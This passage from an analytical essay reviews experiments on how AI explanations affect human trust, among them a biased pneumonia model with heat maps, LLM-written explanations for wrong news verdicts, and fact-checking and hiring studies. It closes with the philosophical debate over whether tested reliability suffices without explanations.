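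These participants had a clue that the explanations were unfaithful and apparently missed it. Yet a random line of lyrics is hardly a wristwatch, because people expect lyrics to matter in a song contest, and ChatGPT supplied a story about why each line did. The study therefore shows little about reasons that look irrelevant. (Persuasive explanations for wrong answers are a separate problem.)

### A pneumonia model that used age

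The Michigan pneumonia study is much larger, and its irrelevant reasons were meant to be easy to notice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, who published it in *JAMA* in December 2023, gave clinicians diagnostic predictions from deliberately biased models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team trained one of these models to predict a patient's age from a chest X-ray but told clinicians that it predicted pneumonia. The model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia.

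Some clinicians also saw heat maps. On an X-ray from a patient with pneumonia, the map for an ordinary model marked part of the lung. The map for the age model marked the collarbones, other bones of the chest and the vertebrae, since low bone density is a sign of old age. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so any clinician could tell these were the wrong places to look.

The study had a practical purpose, since the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. If clinicians recognise bad reasoning, they can protect patients from a biased model. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives the example of a model that learns from records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, and so treats being female as a sign of lower risk.

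The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 226 were randomly assigned to see predictions with heat maps and 231 to see predictions alone. In an online survey, they read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

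Clinicians diagnosed the first two patients without help, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Miliard explains in *JAMA research* that three of the six predictions came from standard models and three from biased ones, so each clinician saw both kinds.

Without help, they were right 73 percent of the time. The table gives their accuracy with help, as reported in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope.

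| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The drop came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed illnesses their patients did not have. In one case that the university describes, the patient had no pneumonia and the map marked areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia.

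If the heat maps had led clinicians to ignore the biased predictions and rely on their own judgement, the clinicians' accuracy would have been around 73 percent. With the maps, they recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 percentage points they had lost, or about a fifth, and even this improvement was not statistically significant. The maps may still have had a small benefit that the test did not detect, but they clearly did not protect patients as regulators had hoped.

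Jabbour told The Hospitalist that she and her colleagues had designed the explanations to be obvious, with the model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the illness. They had predicted that clinicians would notice this and stop relying on the model.

Accuracy measures reliance, so the result does not show how much clinicians trusted the models. Some may have doubted the age model but still let its predictions influence them, particularly in a survey, where a mistake would not harm any patient.

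The study also compared irrelevant heat maps only with no heat maps, not with relevant ones for the same wrong predictions. A map that marked the lungs might have been more convincing and lowered clinicians' accuracy further, so the study can't show that the marked area's relevance made no difference. It does show that irrelevance was not enough to make most clinicians discard a bad prediction.

### Why the clinicians may have followed the model

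The Bayesian account describes how far belief should fall once a recipient recognises that a cited feature is irrelevant and treats this as a sign that the source is unreliable. It does not predict how often recipients do both. The pneumonia study can therefore fit the account if participants missed one of these steps, which could have happened for several reasons.

The simplest possibility is that many clinicians barely examined the maps. This would explain why the maps added only 1.5 points to accuracy with standard predictions and 2.2 with biased ones. In a later online study of a decision-support system, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants often spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail.

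Their Eurovision participants may have done the same. Spillner and colleagues saw no sign in the timings that people had ignored the explanations. But the explanation printed in the paper is more than a hundred words long, and most people would take four or five minutes to read ten of that length. Participants spent about three minutes on average reviewing all ten songs. That average includes people who had no explanations to read, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that at least some participants skimmed.

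The photocopier results for small favours fit this explanation too, if they are reliable. Langer and colleagues thought that people pay more attention when granting a request takes more effort, so one might expect clinicians to read carefully. But a survey about imaginary patients may not have prompted that attention, and clinicians in real hospitals face other pressures. In an editorial accompanying the *JAMA* study, Rohan Khera and colleagues at Yale warn that the usual shortage of time will probably worsen automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system over one's own judgement.

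Alternatively, clinicians may have looked at the maps without working out what they meant. The age model's maps highlighted the collar bones but did not show which feature of the bones mattered. To find the flaw, a clinician had to think of bone density, recall that it is related to age, and realize that the model might be relying on age and not detecting pneumonia at all. According to AuntMinnieEurope, 66.7 percent of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographics, so most had no particular reason to think of age.

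Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers gives this explanation some support, since warned participants rejected the defective classifier when they saw named features but not when they saw heat maps. But the comparison is loose. Most of those participants had no professional expertise in the pictures they judged, and the clinicians' task was easier in one respect, because they needed only to see that the highlighted area was outside the lungs, not to identify age as the source of the bias.

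Naming the feature might also have helped less than one would think. Pneumonia is more common among old people, so a clinician who read that the model had relied on age might have found this reasonable. But the other two illnesses are also more common in old age, and she could take the patient's age into account herself. If she then added the model's prediction to her own estimate, she would count age twice, like the recipient who counts the mole's border twice.

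Clinicians may also have noticed that the marked areas were odd and assumed that the system had detected something there that they could not see. This assumption has some basis, since image classifiers do pick up patterns that doctors miss. The Bayesian model can also represent it. Suppose the recipient in the mole example thinks that a reliable classifier would cite something as strange as the watch 60 percent of the time instead of 10. Hearing about the watch then lowers his belief that the mole is malignant from 0.50 to only 0.48, instead of to 0.34.

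There is little direct evidence for this explanation. The four people who chose the salad after placebic explanations said they wanted the best result for their mother, and the four who chose it after real explanations cited the system's high certainty. Neither reason shows that they credited the algorithm with hidden knowledge. The Eurovision participants mostly kept their own answers instead of deferring to the system. Automation bias, the explanation Khera and colleagues give, is compatible with clinicians believing that the system detects more than they do, but also with clinicians never looking at the map.

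Clinicians may also have blamed the heat map rather than the model. Someone who thinks heat maps are unreliable can disregard a highlighted collar bone and still trust the prediction. The watermark experiments showed that this is generally a sensible reaction, but here it would have been a mistake. Seeing good predictions from the standard models may have encouraged this reaction, if clinicians thought all six predictions came from one system whose maps were occasionally faulty.

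Of these explanations, inattention has the best support, though most of the evidence comes from people who were not clinicians. The accuracy figures from the pneumonia study fit any of the explanations, and different ones probably apply to different clinicians. The Bayesian account is therefore hard to refute with such data. It predicts that people lose trust after an irrelevant reason, but when they don't, one can always say that they failed to notice it or drew another conclusion from it. To test the account properly, researchers need to find out separately what each recipient thought the system had relied on.

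The husky experiment did this by asking students how they thought the algorithm told the animals apart. Asking clinicians a similar question after each diagnosis would identify those who knew that the model was using something outside the lungs. If only those clinicians stopped following its predictions, the problem would be that the others had not noticed the bad reason. If they followed the predictions as often as everyone else, then recognising a bad reason was not enough to make them distrust the model, and the Bayesian account would need more than a minor change.

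## When relevant-sounding explanations support false answers

The clinicians in the pneumonia study followed wrong predictions even though the heat maps marked irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Language models create a different problem because they can generate a relevant-sounding reason for almost any answer. So under the Bayesian model, a good justification is little evidence that the answer is right, but it may still persuade the recipient.

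### Wrong verdicts on news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested this in an online experiment with a preregistered main analysis. The 1,192 participants gave 23,840 ratings. Of these participants, 589 judged news headlines, giving 11,780 ratings, and the rest judged trivia.

Participants rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an early language model. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and contraception, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". To explain the correct verdict, GPT-3 wrote that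 the organisation had not mentioned any such event. Its explanation for the wrong verdict was that Planned Parenthood had announced a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology".

The table gives the average ratings after the verdict, derived from the regression results in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper.

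| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong verdicts caused most of the shift in belief. Compared with a correct verdict, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation moved each rating a further quarter of a point, which was enough to make participants find the false headlines more credible, on average, than the true ones.

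Danry and colleagues also conclude that explanations for wrong verdicts are more persuasive than explanations for correct ones. Ratings of false headlines moved by an average of 0.68 points after a wrong verdict with an explanation and 0.39 after a correct one. For true headlines, the figures were 0.94 and 0.54. This comparison was not preregistered, and it has a simpler interpretation. Participants could already tell true headlines from false ones to some extent, so wrong verdicts could move their ratings further. If nearly everyone moved towards the verdict, the ratings of false headlines must have started at about 2.0. A correct verdict could then lower them by at most 1 point, while a wrong one could raise them by up to 3.

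The explanations probably persuaded people partly by giving them new, false information. For the true headline that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland, the explanation for the wrong verdict was that he had never visited troops there. A reader who believes this has a strong reason to reject the headline, whatever she thinks of the system. The participants had only the explanation to go on, whereas the patient who reads about his mole's border can at least look at the mole.

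Danry and colleagues looked at whether some people were better at resisting the explanations. Participants who scored well on a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people question the first answer that comes to mind, were not clearly less affected. Those who trusted AI more gave more weight to wrong verdicts, but the explanations did not increase that weight more for them than for others.

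If anything, the explanation supporting a false headline was more persuasive to participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. Danry and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident. But participants seem to have rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, which may have made them feel well informed.

### Explanations that did not support the verdict

Of the experiments on verbal explanations covered here, Danry and colleagues' comes closest to testing relevance. They classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the system's verdict on a headline was right. When the system wrongly called a false headline true, belief in the headline averaged 2.58 with a valid explanation and 2.35 with an invalid one, a statistically significant difference. When the system wrongly called a true headline false, validity made almost no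 difference (2.48 and 2.46).

The first result suggests that people sometimes notice when a reason does not support a claim. Danry and colleagues go further and conclude that invalid explanations had no effect on belief in false headlines. Even if they are right, the results give no sign that these explanations lowered belief below the level that the verdict alone produced, the way learning about the wristwatch should.

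Both 2.58 and 2.35 are also below 2.64, the average for all false headlines that came with a wrong verdict and an explanation. This is inconsistent, because an overall average can't be higher than the average of every group it covers. The analysis probably included participants who saw no explanations. The earlier version describes the analysis as limited to ratings with explanations, but its results list all 11,780 headline ratings. If half of the participants never saw the explanations, the effect on those who did may be larger than these figures indicate.

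Alternatively, the difference may come from the headlines. Each false headline had only one explanation for the wrong verdict, so the researchers compared four headlines that had valid explanations with seven others that had invalid ones. The seven included a report that former vice-president Dick Cheney had been executed at Guantánamo Bay, which many people would probably have doubted whatever the explanation.

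Logical validity is also different from relevance, as some of the items show.

| Headline | Wrong verdict | Explanation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk offers to buy and then delete Facebook | True | He has offered to buy Facebook | Valid |
| Michelle Obama files for divorce | True | A quotation about being the same person on the campaign trail and in the Oval Office | Invalid |
| Dick Cheney hanged at Guantánamo Bay | True | A captioned photograph shows the execution | Invalid |
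| Biden's approval ratings fall in a new poll | False | A Republican activist's website helped pay for the poll | Invalid |

The quotation about the campaign trail has nothing to do with a divorce. But a photograph of an execution would be strong evidence that the execution took place, even though someone could have faked it. The explanation about Musk counts as valid although it only repeats half of the headline. So the "invalid" group contained some relevant reasons, and the "valid" group contained at least one that was nearly placebic.

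The explanation about the poll is an undercutting defeater. If a partisan group paid for the poll, readers have less reason to believe it, but the president's ratings may still have fallen. This could be why validity mattered less for true headlines. Casting doubt on a report's source may be enough to make readers doubt the report, even without proof that it is false.

An additional analysis in the earlier version comes closer to measuring relevance as readers perceive it. GPT-4, a later language model, estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 how likely the public would be to think that each statement in an explanation supported the verdict. For false headlines that the system called true, an increase of 0.1 in this estimate was associated with an increase in belief of about 0.13 points. GPT-4's estimates of how true the statements would seem made no significant difference.

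This suggests that readers respond to whether a reason seems to support the claim. But the analysis used GPT-4's guesses instead of the readers' own judgements, and the researchers had not planned it in advance. They had also selected explanations that were close in meaning to the headlines, to keep out irrelevant or incoherent ones, so the experiment included few reasons as plainly irrelevant as the wristwatch.

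### Answers that are hard to judge

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, propose that an explanation's effect depends on how easily people can judge the answer without it. When this is easy, an explanation may help them find a flaw in the system, as happened with the snow behind the wolf. Otherwise, they have to rely on other cues, such as how convincing the explanation is.

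Sadeghi and colleagues tested the second case with 162 participants, who sorted items into categories with the help of a system called SAL3. People would find it hard to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one in these tasks. SAL3 chose its answers at random and was wrong half the time. Participants gave their own answer to each of eight tasks, saw SAL3's answer, and then kept or changed theirs. One group also saw explanations that justified SAL3's answer whether or not it was right.

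Participants who saw explanations changed their answers to match SAL3's more often than those who saw none. They were also more confident in their final answers and rated their trust in SAL3 higher. SAL3's answers were only guesses, so this extra trust was undeserved. But all the tasks were hard to judge, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations would have had less influence on easier ones.

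In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied how more than 200 participants responded to explanations designed to make wrong answers persuasive. Most participants based their trust on the explanation rather than on the underlying facts or the AI system. Participants reported almost the same trust in wrong answers with these explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones. If people judge an answer only by its explanation, they won't be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one when the explanation is good enough.

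The trivia part of the headline experiment fits Sadeghi and colleagues' proposal less well. Participants thought they knew less about the false trivia statements than about the false headlines (2.25 versus 2.71 on a five-point scale), so under that proposal explanations should have influenced them more. But the explanations made no significant difference. Belief in the false trivia statements averaged 2.29 after a correct verdict, 3.48 after a wrong verdict alone, and 3.47 after a wrong verdict with an explanation.

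Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less persuading about trivia because less is at stake. Perhaps participants who had no idea how many lifts the Empire State Building has just accepted the verdict, so the explanation had little effect. But this would not account for the results with SAL3, whose users were also unsure of the answers and were still influenced by the explanations. The studies used different tasks and different explanations, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference in results.

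### Features that persuade and features that predict a right answer

Explanations for right and wrong answers may still differ in ways that a careful reader could use. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, looked for such differences in two quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two of the systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving its final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 such decisions.

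In one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. A system answered carbon with 93 percent confidence. Its reasoning was correct, but its arithmetic was wrong. Boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9, so the answer is nitrogen, number 7. The players had already answered nitrogen and kept that answer. The explanation for carbon cited the right features, so a reader could discover the mistake only by checking the arithmetic.

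Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the system's answer was right and whether the team would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76 percent accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72 percent). The features that predicted the team's choice were more superficial, such as quotations (70 percent), similarity of meaning (66 percent) and overlapping words (63 percent). Only one feature, evidence grounding, was among the six best predictors of both. An explanation has evidence grounding when it refers to specific evidence, such as the clues in the question.

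The figures for understanding and coherence may be too favourable. A language model rated both, and it may have given higher ratings when it detected that the answer was correct. About 59 percent of the systems' answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been accurate fairly often, unless the researchers balanced the sample.

The figures for quotations do not show that quotations persuaded anyone, because the researchers did not vary the explanations and a system that quotes the question may also differ from others in ways the players noticed. One of the researchers watched recordings of the tournaments and noted what the teams relied on when they revised their guesses. Agreement between AI systems accounted for 54.8 percent of these decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0 percent, and explanations for 4.4 percent.

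The players' preferences, whatever they were, did little harm in this game. The teams' first guesses were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. Teams with a correct first guess gave it up for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7 percent of cases. Teams also improved with practice at choosing between the two systems when they disagreed, picking the right one 27.1 percent of the time at first and 75.0 percent later on. Besides each system's explanations, they had a growing record of its successes and failures to judge by.

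Gor and colleagues describe a team that made good use of evidence grounding. One system gave the same answer as the players' guess, with 95 percent confidence. The other gave a different answer with 80 percent confidence, but its explanation cited the text of the question. The players trusted that citation more and switched to the second system's answer, which was correct. They knew the question, so they could tell whether the citation was accurate.

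### Checking a verdict against the evidence

People often don't check explanations, even when they could. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, compare a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. The owner soon learns how far to trust these predictions because she can see when the machine stops. Chatbot users seldom make a comparable check. According to a figure cited by Lack and colleagues, less than 1 percent of Google users click on a link to verify an AI-written summary.

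They conclude that people should not ask language models to give reasons for their answers, because users mistake the reasons for a record of how the model reached the answer. They support this with argument rather than an experiment, and the quiz results suggest it may go too far. Gor and colleagues report that teams abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when explanations cited specific clues. But this was also a correlation, and those players could compare the explanation with the question.

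Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons easy in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checking system, which gave the correct verdict on half of them. For each claim, participants saw the system's verdict and its level of certainty, and could open each of the two documents behind the verdict with one click. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

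One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as people had used to build it. A document explained that the claim came from a misleading quotation. The original author had written that a badly placed windmill might never produce that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A participant who opened the document could see that the claim left out the part about good sites.

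One group of participants saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty. A third group saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the level of certainty. The table shows how often each group used the system's verdict.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 76% | 71% | 73% |
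| Wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, with or without an explanation. They said they had relied on the documents in 68 percent of their decisions, more than on any other source, and only three people never opened one. Several said they compared the verdict with the documents and trusted the system less if the two conflicted. Explanations sometimes helped them check the verdict. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

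Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the documents let people assess the verdicts successfully. That is plausible, but every participant had access, so they did not test it. Some participants may have recognised wrong verdicts from what they already knew, although participants reported relying on their own knowledge in only 20 percent of decisions. Even with access, participants used more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

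Explanations also seem to have replaced some of the checking. Participants without an explanation opened 83 percent of the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent in the other two groups, though these figures may instead be the likelihood of opening every document. Checking less did no measurable harm in the experiment, where the documents were next to the verdict and the researchers had asked people to judge the system, but someone reading a chatbot's answer at home has less reason to check.

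In a study of job applications, explanations did harm even though the evidence was available. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to judge the suitability of six applicants, given each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. Three scores were accurate and three were 40 percent too low. Half of the participants also saw explanations of the scores.

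Participants trusted the system less after inaccurate scores and moved their own ratings further from those scores. Hunsicker and colleagues attribute the loss of trust to expectation violations. The recipient expects the score to match what she sees in the CV, and when it doesn't, she doubts the system. In their statistical analysis, these violations accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust and part of its effect on participants' ratings.

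This account is plausible and resembles what happens when a patient hears that a classifier relied on his wristwatch. But Hunsicker and colleagues measured expectation violations without varying them, so people who already distrusted the system may have been more likely to report that it had disappointed them. The researchers also gave expectation violations this central role only when they revised their theory after preregistering the study.

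The researchers had predicted that explanations would make the mismatch between CV and score easier to notice, but they did not. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference to participants' ratings. When the scores were too low, participants who saw explanations gave ratings closer to those scores than participants who did not, even though both groups had the CVs.

Warren and colleagues found no sign that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, while Hunsicker and colleagues did. This may be partly because they measured reliance differently. Warren's participants could only use a verdict or decline it, whereas Hunsicker's could move a little towards a wrong score without accepting it. Such small shifts would be hard to detect in a yes-or-no choice.

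The evidence also differed. The windmill document shows directly what is wrong with the claim, while a CV lists an applicant's qualifications and leaves the reader to decide how much each one matters. An explanation can influence that decision. A low score that seems absurd on its own may look reasonable once the explanation draws attention to a gap in the applicant's experience.

Checking probably works when recipients have evidence besides the explanation and can tell what that evidence implies about the claim. The players could do the sum about boron and fluorine, and Warren's participants could read the documents, but the people who judged headlines had only the explanation and what they already knew. None of these experiments gave evidence to some participants and withheld it from others, so this conclusion rests on comparing studies that differed in many other ways.

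Even then, recipients have to judge whether the evidence is good. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources from the documents, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was reputable. A language model can supply statistics as easily as reasons. If a system also chooses which documents to show, it may show only those that support its verdict. Recipients are therefore safer with evidence they can find or examine without its help.

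## Whether cited features give a reason for belief: the philosophical dispute

A recipient can also have evidence from tests of a system's accuracy, without seeing its explanations. Philosophers disagree about whether a doctor who knows a system has done well in such tests still needs to know which features it used.

Ferrario and Loi describe a case in which an experienced dermatologist examines a skin lesion and reaches the opposite diagnosis from an AI system. She is tempted to ignore the system, but she knows that it is more accurate on average than doctors with her experience. She looks at a heat map and sees that the pixels that contributed most to the system's diagnosis are far from the lesion. She thinks it very unlikely that those pixels have anything to do with the disease, so she follows her own judgement.

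Some arguments about such cases concern evidence about whether the lesion is cancerous, and some concern evidence of the system's reliability. Others concern responsibility, meaning what the dermatologist has to know before she can answer for her decision.

### What the record implies on its own

Suppose the dermatologist has not yet seen the heat map. To use invented numbers, the system is right on 90 percent of lesions, she is right on 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree on 26, and the system will be right in 18 of these, or 69 percent. If she knows nothing else, she should follow the system when they disagree. Its advantage is larger if some lesions are hard for both of them. If both are wrong on 5 lesions in 100 instead of 2, the system is right in 15 of their 20 disagreements, or 75 percent.

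With the first set of numbers, the heat map should change her mind only if maps like it are more than 2.25 times as common when the system is wrong as when it is right. In that case, the map is an undercutting defeater strong enough to make her own diagnosis more likely to be right than the system's. But she does not know how common such maps are, so she relies on her knowledge of skin and on the map being accurate. The watermark experiments give some reason to doubt the map's accuracy.

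### Why a doctor might need the system's reasons

One argument for explanations concerns disagreement between a system and its user. Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, point out that a doctor who receives a conflicting diagnosis needs to know whether the system took her evidence into account. If it did, its diagnosis may be a reason to give up her own; otherwise, her evidence may be a reason to reject the system's diagnosis.

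They illustrate this with a 32-year-old woman who has dark urine, a fever and a dry cough. A system diagnoses a form of anaemia in which the body destroys its own red blood cells. The doctor asks why it could not be acute leukaemia, which would also explain these symptoms. The system responds that leukaemia would not explain two blood test results, one of which is the absence of immature cells known as blasts. This reply is evidence about the claim, because the doctor can check the results herself and they count against leukaemia no matter who points them out.

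The dermatologist's heat map is much less informative. It suggests that the system overlooked the evidence she used, but it gives her no new information about the lesion and no reason to think that her diagnosis is wrong.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that explanations matter for responsibility. In their example, a personnel manager, Herbert, rejects an applicant, April, on a system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but an independent body has accredited it, so Herbert has good reason to think it fair. He knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know he is discriminating against her. According to Baum and colleagues, he is therefore not morally responsible for the discrimination, and possibly nobody is. If he had seen that the system relied on April's college,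 hobbies and postcode, he might have noticed that these were proxies for race.

In a second version, Herbert thinks April is one of the three best applicants, but the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected something he missed, for example that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues consider any decision he makes arbitrary and conclude that he isn't directly responsible for it.

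The dermatologist's decision would not be arbitrary even without the heat map, because she could rely on the system's better record. Baum and colleagues concede that a known record eases the problem, but they reply that the human and the system may have equally good records. They add that a record can be hard to establish, since a company seldom finds out whether it rejected the best applicant. Their reply is weaker in dermatology, where a biopsy usually shows who was right.

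Their conclusion about responsibility also seems too strong. Doctors often have to choose between two treatments without knowing which will work better, and we still hold them responsible for choosing. Someone who knows she may be making a mistake is in a different position from Herbert in the first version, who had no idea he might be discriminating.

Baum and colleagues are more convincing about how reasons help to resolve a disagreement. Two parties may disagree about the facts, as when the system counts fewer years of work experience than Herbert does. Or they may agree on the facts but disagree about how much they matter or which conclusion they support. With skin lesions, a system might fail to detect a grey pattern that the dermatologist can see. It might also treat dark pigment as a sign that the lesion is harmless, as ModelDerm did, and a heat map would not reveal this.

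Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, connects the need for explanations with patients' right to take part in decisions. Holm contrasts two positions. On the Validation View, a clinician may use a system's output if the system has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, the clinician also needs an explanation of why the system produced that output.

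Holm defends the Explanation View with an example from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her how accurate the system is and what side effects to expect, but not why this treatment is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm doubts that the woman can make an informed choice on that basis.

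As Holm says, this argument is about responsibility for acting. He grants that testing may give the doctor good reason to believe that the system is right, and that in some cases she may defer to it for that reason alone. The further requirement comes from the ideal of shared decisions, so it has more force when the patient is choosing a treatment than when the dermatologist is only checking whether a lesion is cancerous.

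Even for treatment, an explanation of the system may not show the patient what she wants to know, which is why the operation would be better for her. A list of influential features explains why the system ranked the operation first. If the list cited an inherited mutation that makes cancer in the other breast more likely, the doctor could explain that danger to her, but they would both learn little from an obscure pattern in her records.

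### Cited features as public justification

In science, researchers have to give reasons that others can examine. Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher of science, argues that researchers who use opaque AI cannot meet this requirement. In Koskinen's view, nobody can take informed responsibility for how such a system classifies data, so other scientists have no rational basis for trusting the results. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that explanations can supply the missing reasons.

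Peters gives the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. She points to amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of the disease, and adds that she trained on thousands of scans and that her earlier classifications were highly accurate. Together these seem to justify her conclusion, although nobody can observe how she reached it. Peters argues that an opaque system's conclusions can be justified in much the same way, because a method such as LIME can show which features the system used and documents can describe its training and accuracy.

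Of the neuroradiologist's three reasons, however, only the plaques are evidence about the claim itself that another doctor can look at. Her training and record are evidence about her as a source. Chanda and colleagues warned that a doctor who sees only a highlighted area may assume the system used whatever the doctor would have looked for there. Holm suggests adding written explanations that name the feature, as the melanoma system did.

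Peters also points out that human minds are opaque. A radiologist can't be sure that she has named everything that influenced her, so if opacity ruled out trust, we could not trust any scientist. This is a good reply to anyone who demands complete transparency, but it doesn't show that the explanations AI systems now give are as good as a radiologist's, and Peters doesn't claim it does.

He recommends that developers check explanations in several ways, such as covering the highlighted area to see whether the system's performance drops. Such checks show whether the system used a feature, but not whether the feature is diagnostic.

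Peters denies that reliability is enough for scientists to trust a system's developers. He also expects the developers to work with scientific experts, monitor the system, and make sure its explanations are understandable, plausible and sufficiently faithful. By these standards, the dermatologist's heat map is a useful public reason even though it counts against the system, because her colleagues could see from it why she doubted the verdict.

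### When tested reliability might be enough

On the opposing view, the dermatologist should ask how often the system is right but need not ask why. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that opaque systems in medicine are less of a problem for knowledge than many scholars believe. Their position, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor can thus be justified in accepting a chemotherapy dose that a reliable system has calculated, even if nobody can say how it arrived at that dose.

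This argument is about evidence of the source's reliability. Durán and Jongsma add that explanations don't remove opacity. The question then arises whether the method that produced the heat map is reliable.

The bioethicist Alex London reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with the rest of medicine. Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. If they insisted on explanations at the expense of accuracy, London argues, some patients would go undiagnosed and others would have unnecessary tests. Defenders of the Validation View likewise point out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism is still unknown after decades of research, because randomised trials have shown that they help.

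Computational reliabilism takes some account of features. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, notes that the theory's definition of reliability includes expert knowledge as well as test scores. In his example, a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might score well in a test, but it would not count as reliable because experts do not regard the shape of a face as a reliable sign of criminality. On this reading, the two sides are closer than they seem, because experts judge whether the features make sense before anyone uses the system, and the individual doctor doesn't have to repeat that judgement for each patient.

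Critics have questioned how much follows from reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but argue that someone can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list two common worries: whether reliability can replace transparency and whether it is enough for trust.

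In a later exchange about trust, Baron (2025) argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that explainability is plausibly necessary for some kinds of trust, but not for the kinds that are appropriate for AI. Holm's article helps to make sense of this by distinguishing between trusting a friend because we think she means well and trusting a thermometer because it is usually right. A system without motives can be trustworthy only in the second way.

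Ning Fan's *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) replies to Baron. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron thinks we can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if we have a sound inductive basis for doing so, while Fan thinks the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson largely sides with Baron and argues that his case is stronger than Fan allows.

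An inductive basis would be, for example, a long series of correct diagnoses, so Baron and Robertson are mainly concerned with evidence about the source. Their position seems right for thermometers, which people trusted long before they understood heat. It is harder to apply to a classifier. An induction is sound only if the new case resembles the old ones, and when the system is opaque, it can be difficult to know which resemblances matter.

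Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, describe a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90 percent accurate on well-lit, perfectly centred photographs. It was much less accurate in clinics, where many pictures were blurred, dark or off-centre, and it could not read some pictures at all. They also describe a melanoma classifier that learned mainly from pictures of light-skinned people and is therefore probably less reliable for patients with darker skin.

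If the dermatologist's patient has dark skin, the system's average accuracy may be a poor guide to whether this verdict is correct. She would learn this from how the developers trained the system, not from a heat map. Theunissen and Browning call such information an "institutional explanation". It covers who built the system, what data they used, which patients it is for, and how they keep checking it. This is evidence about the source, and it helps her decide which track record to rely on.

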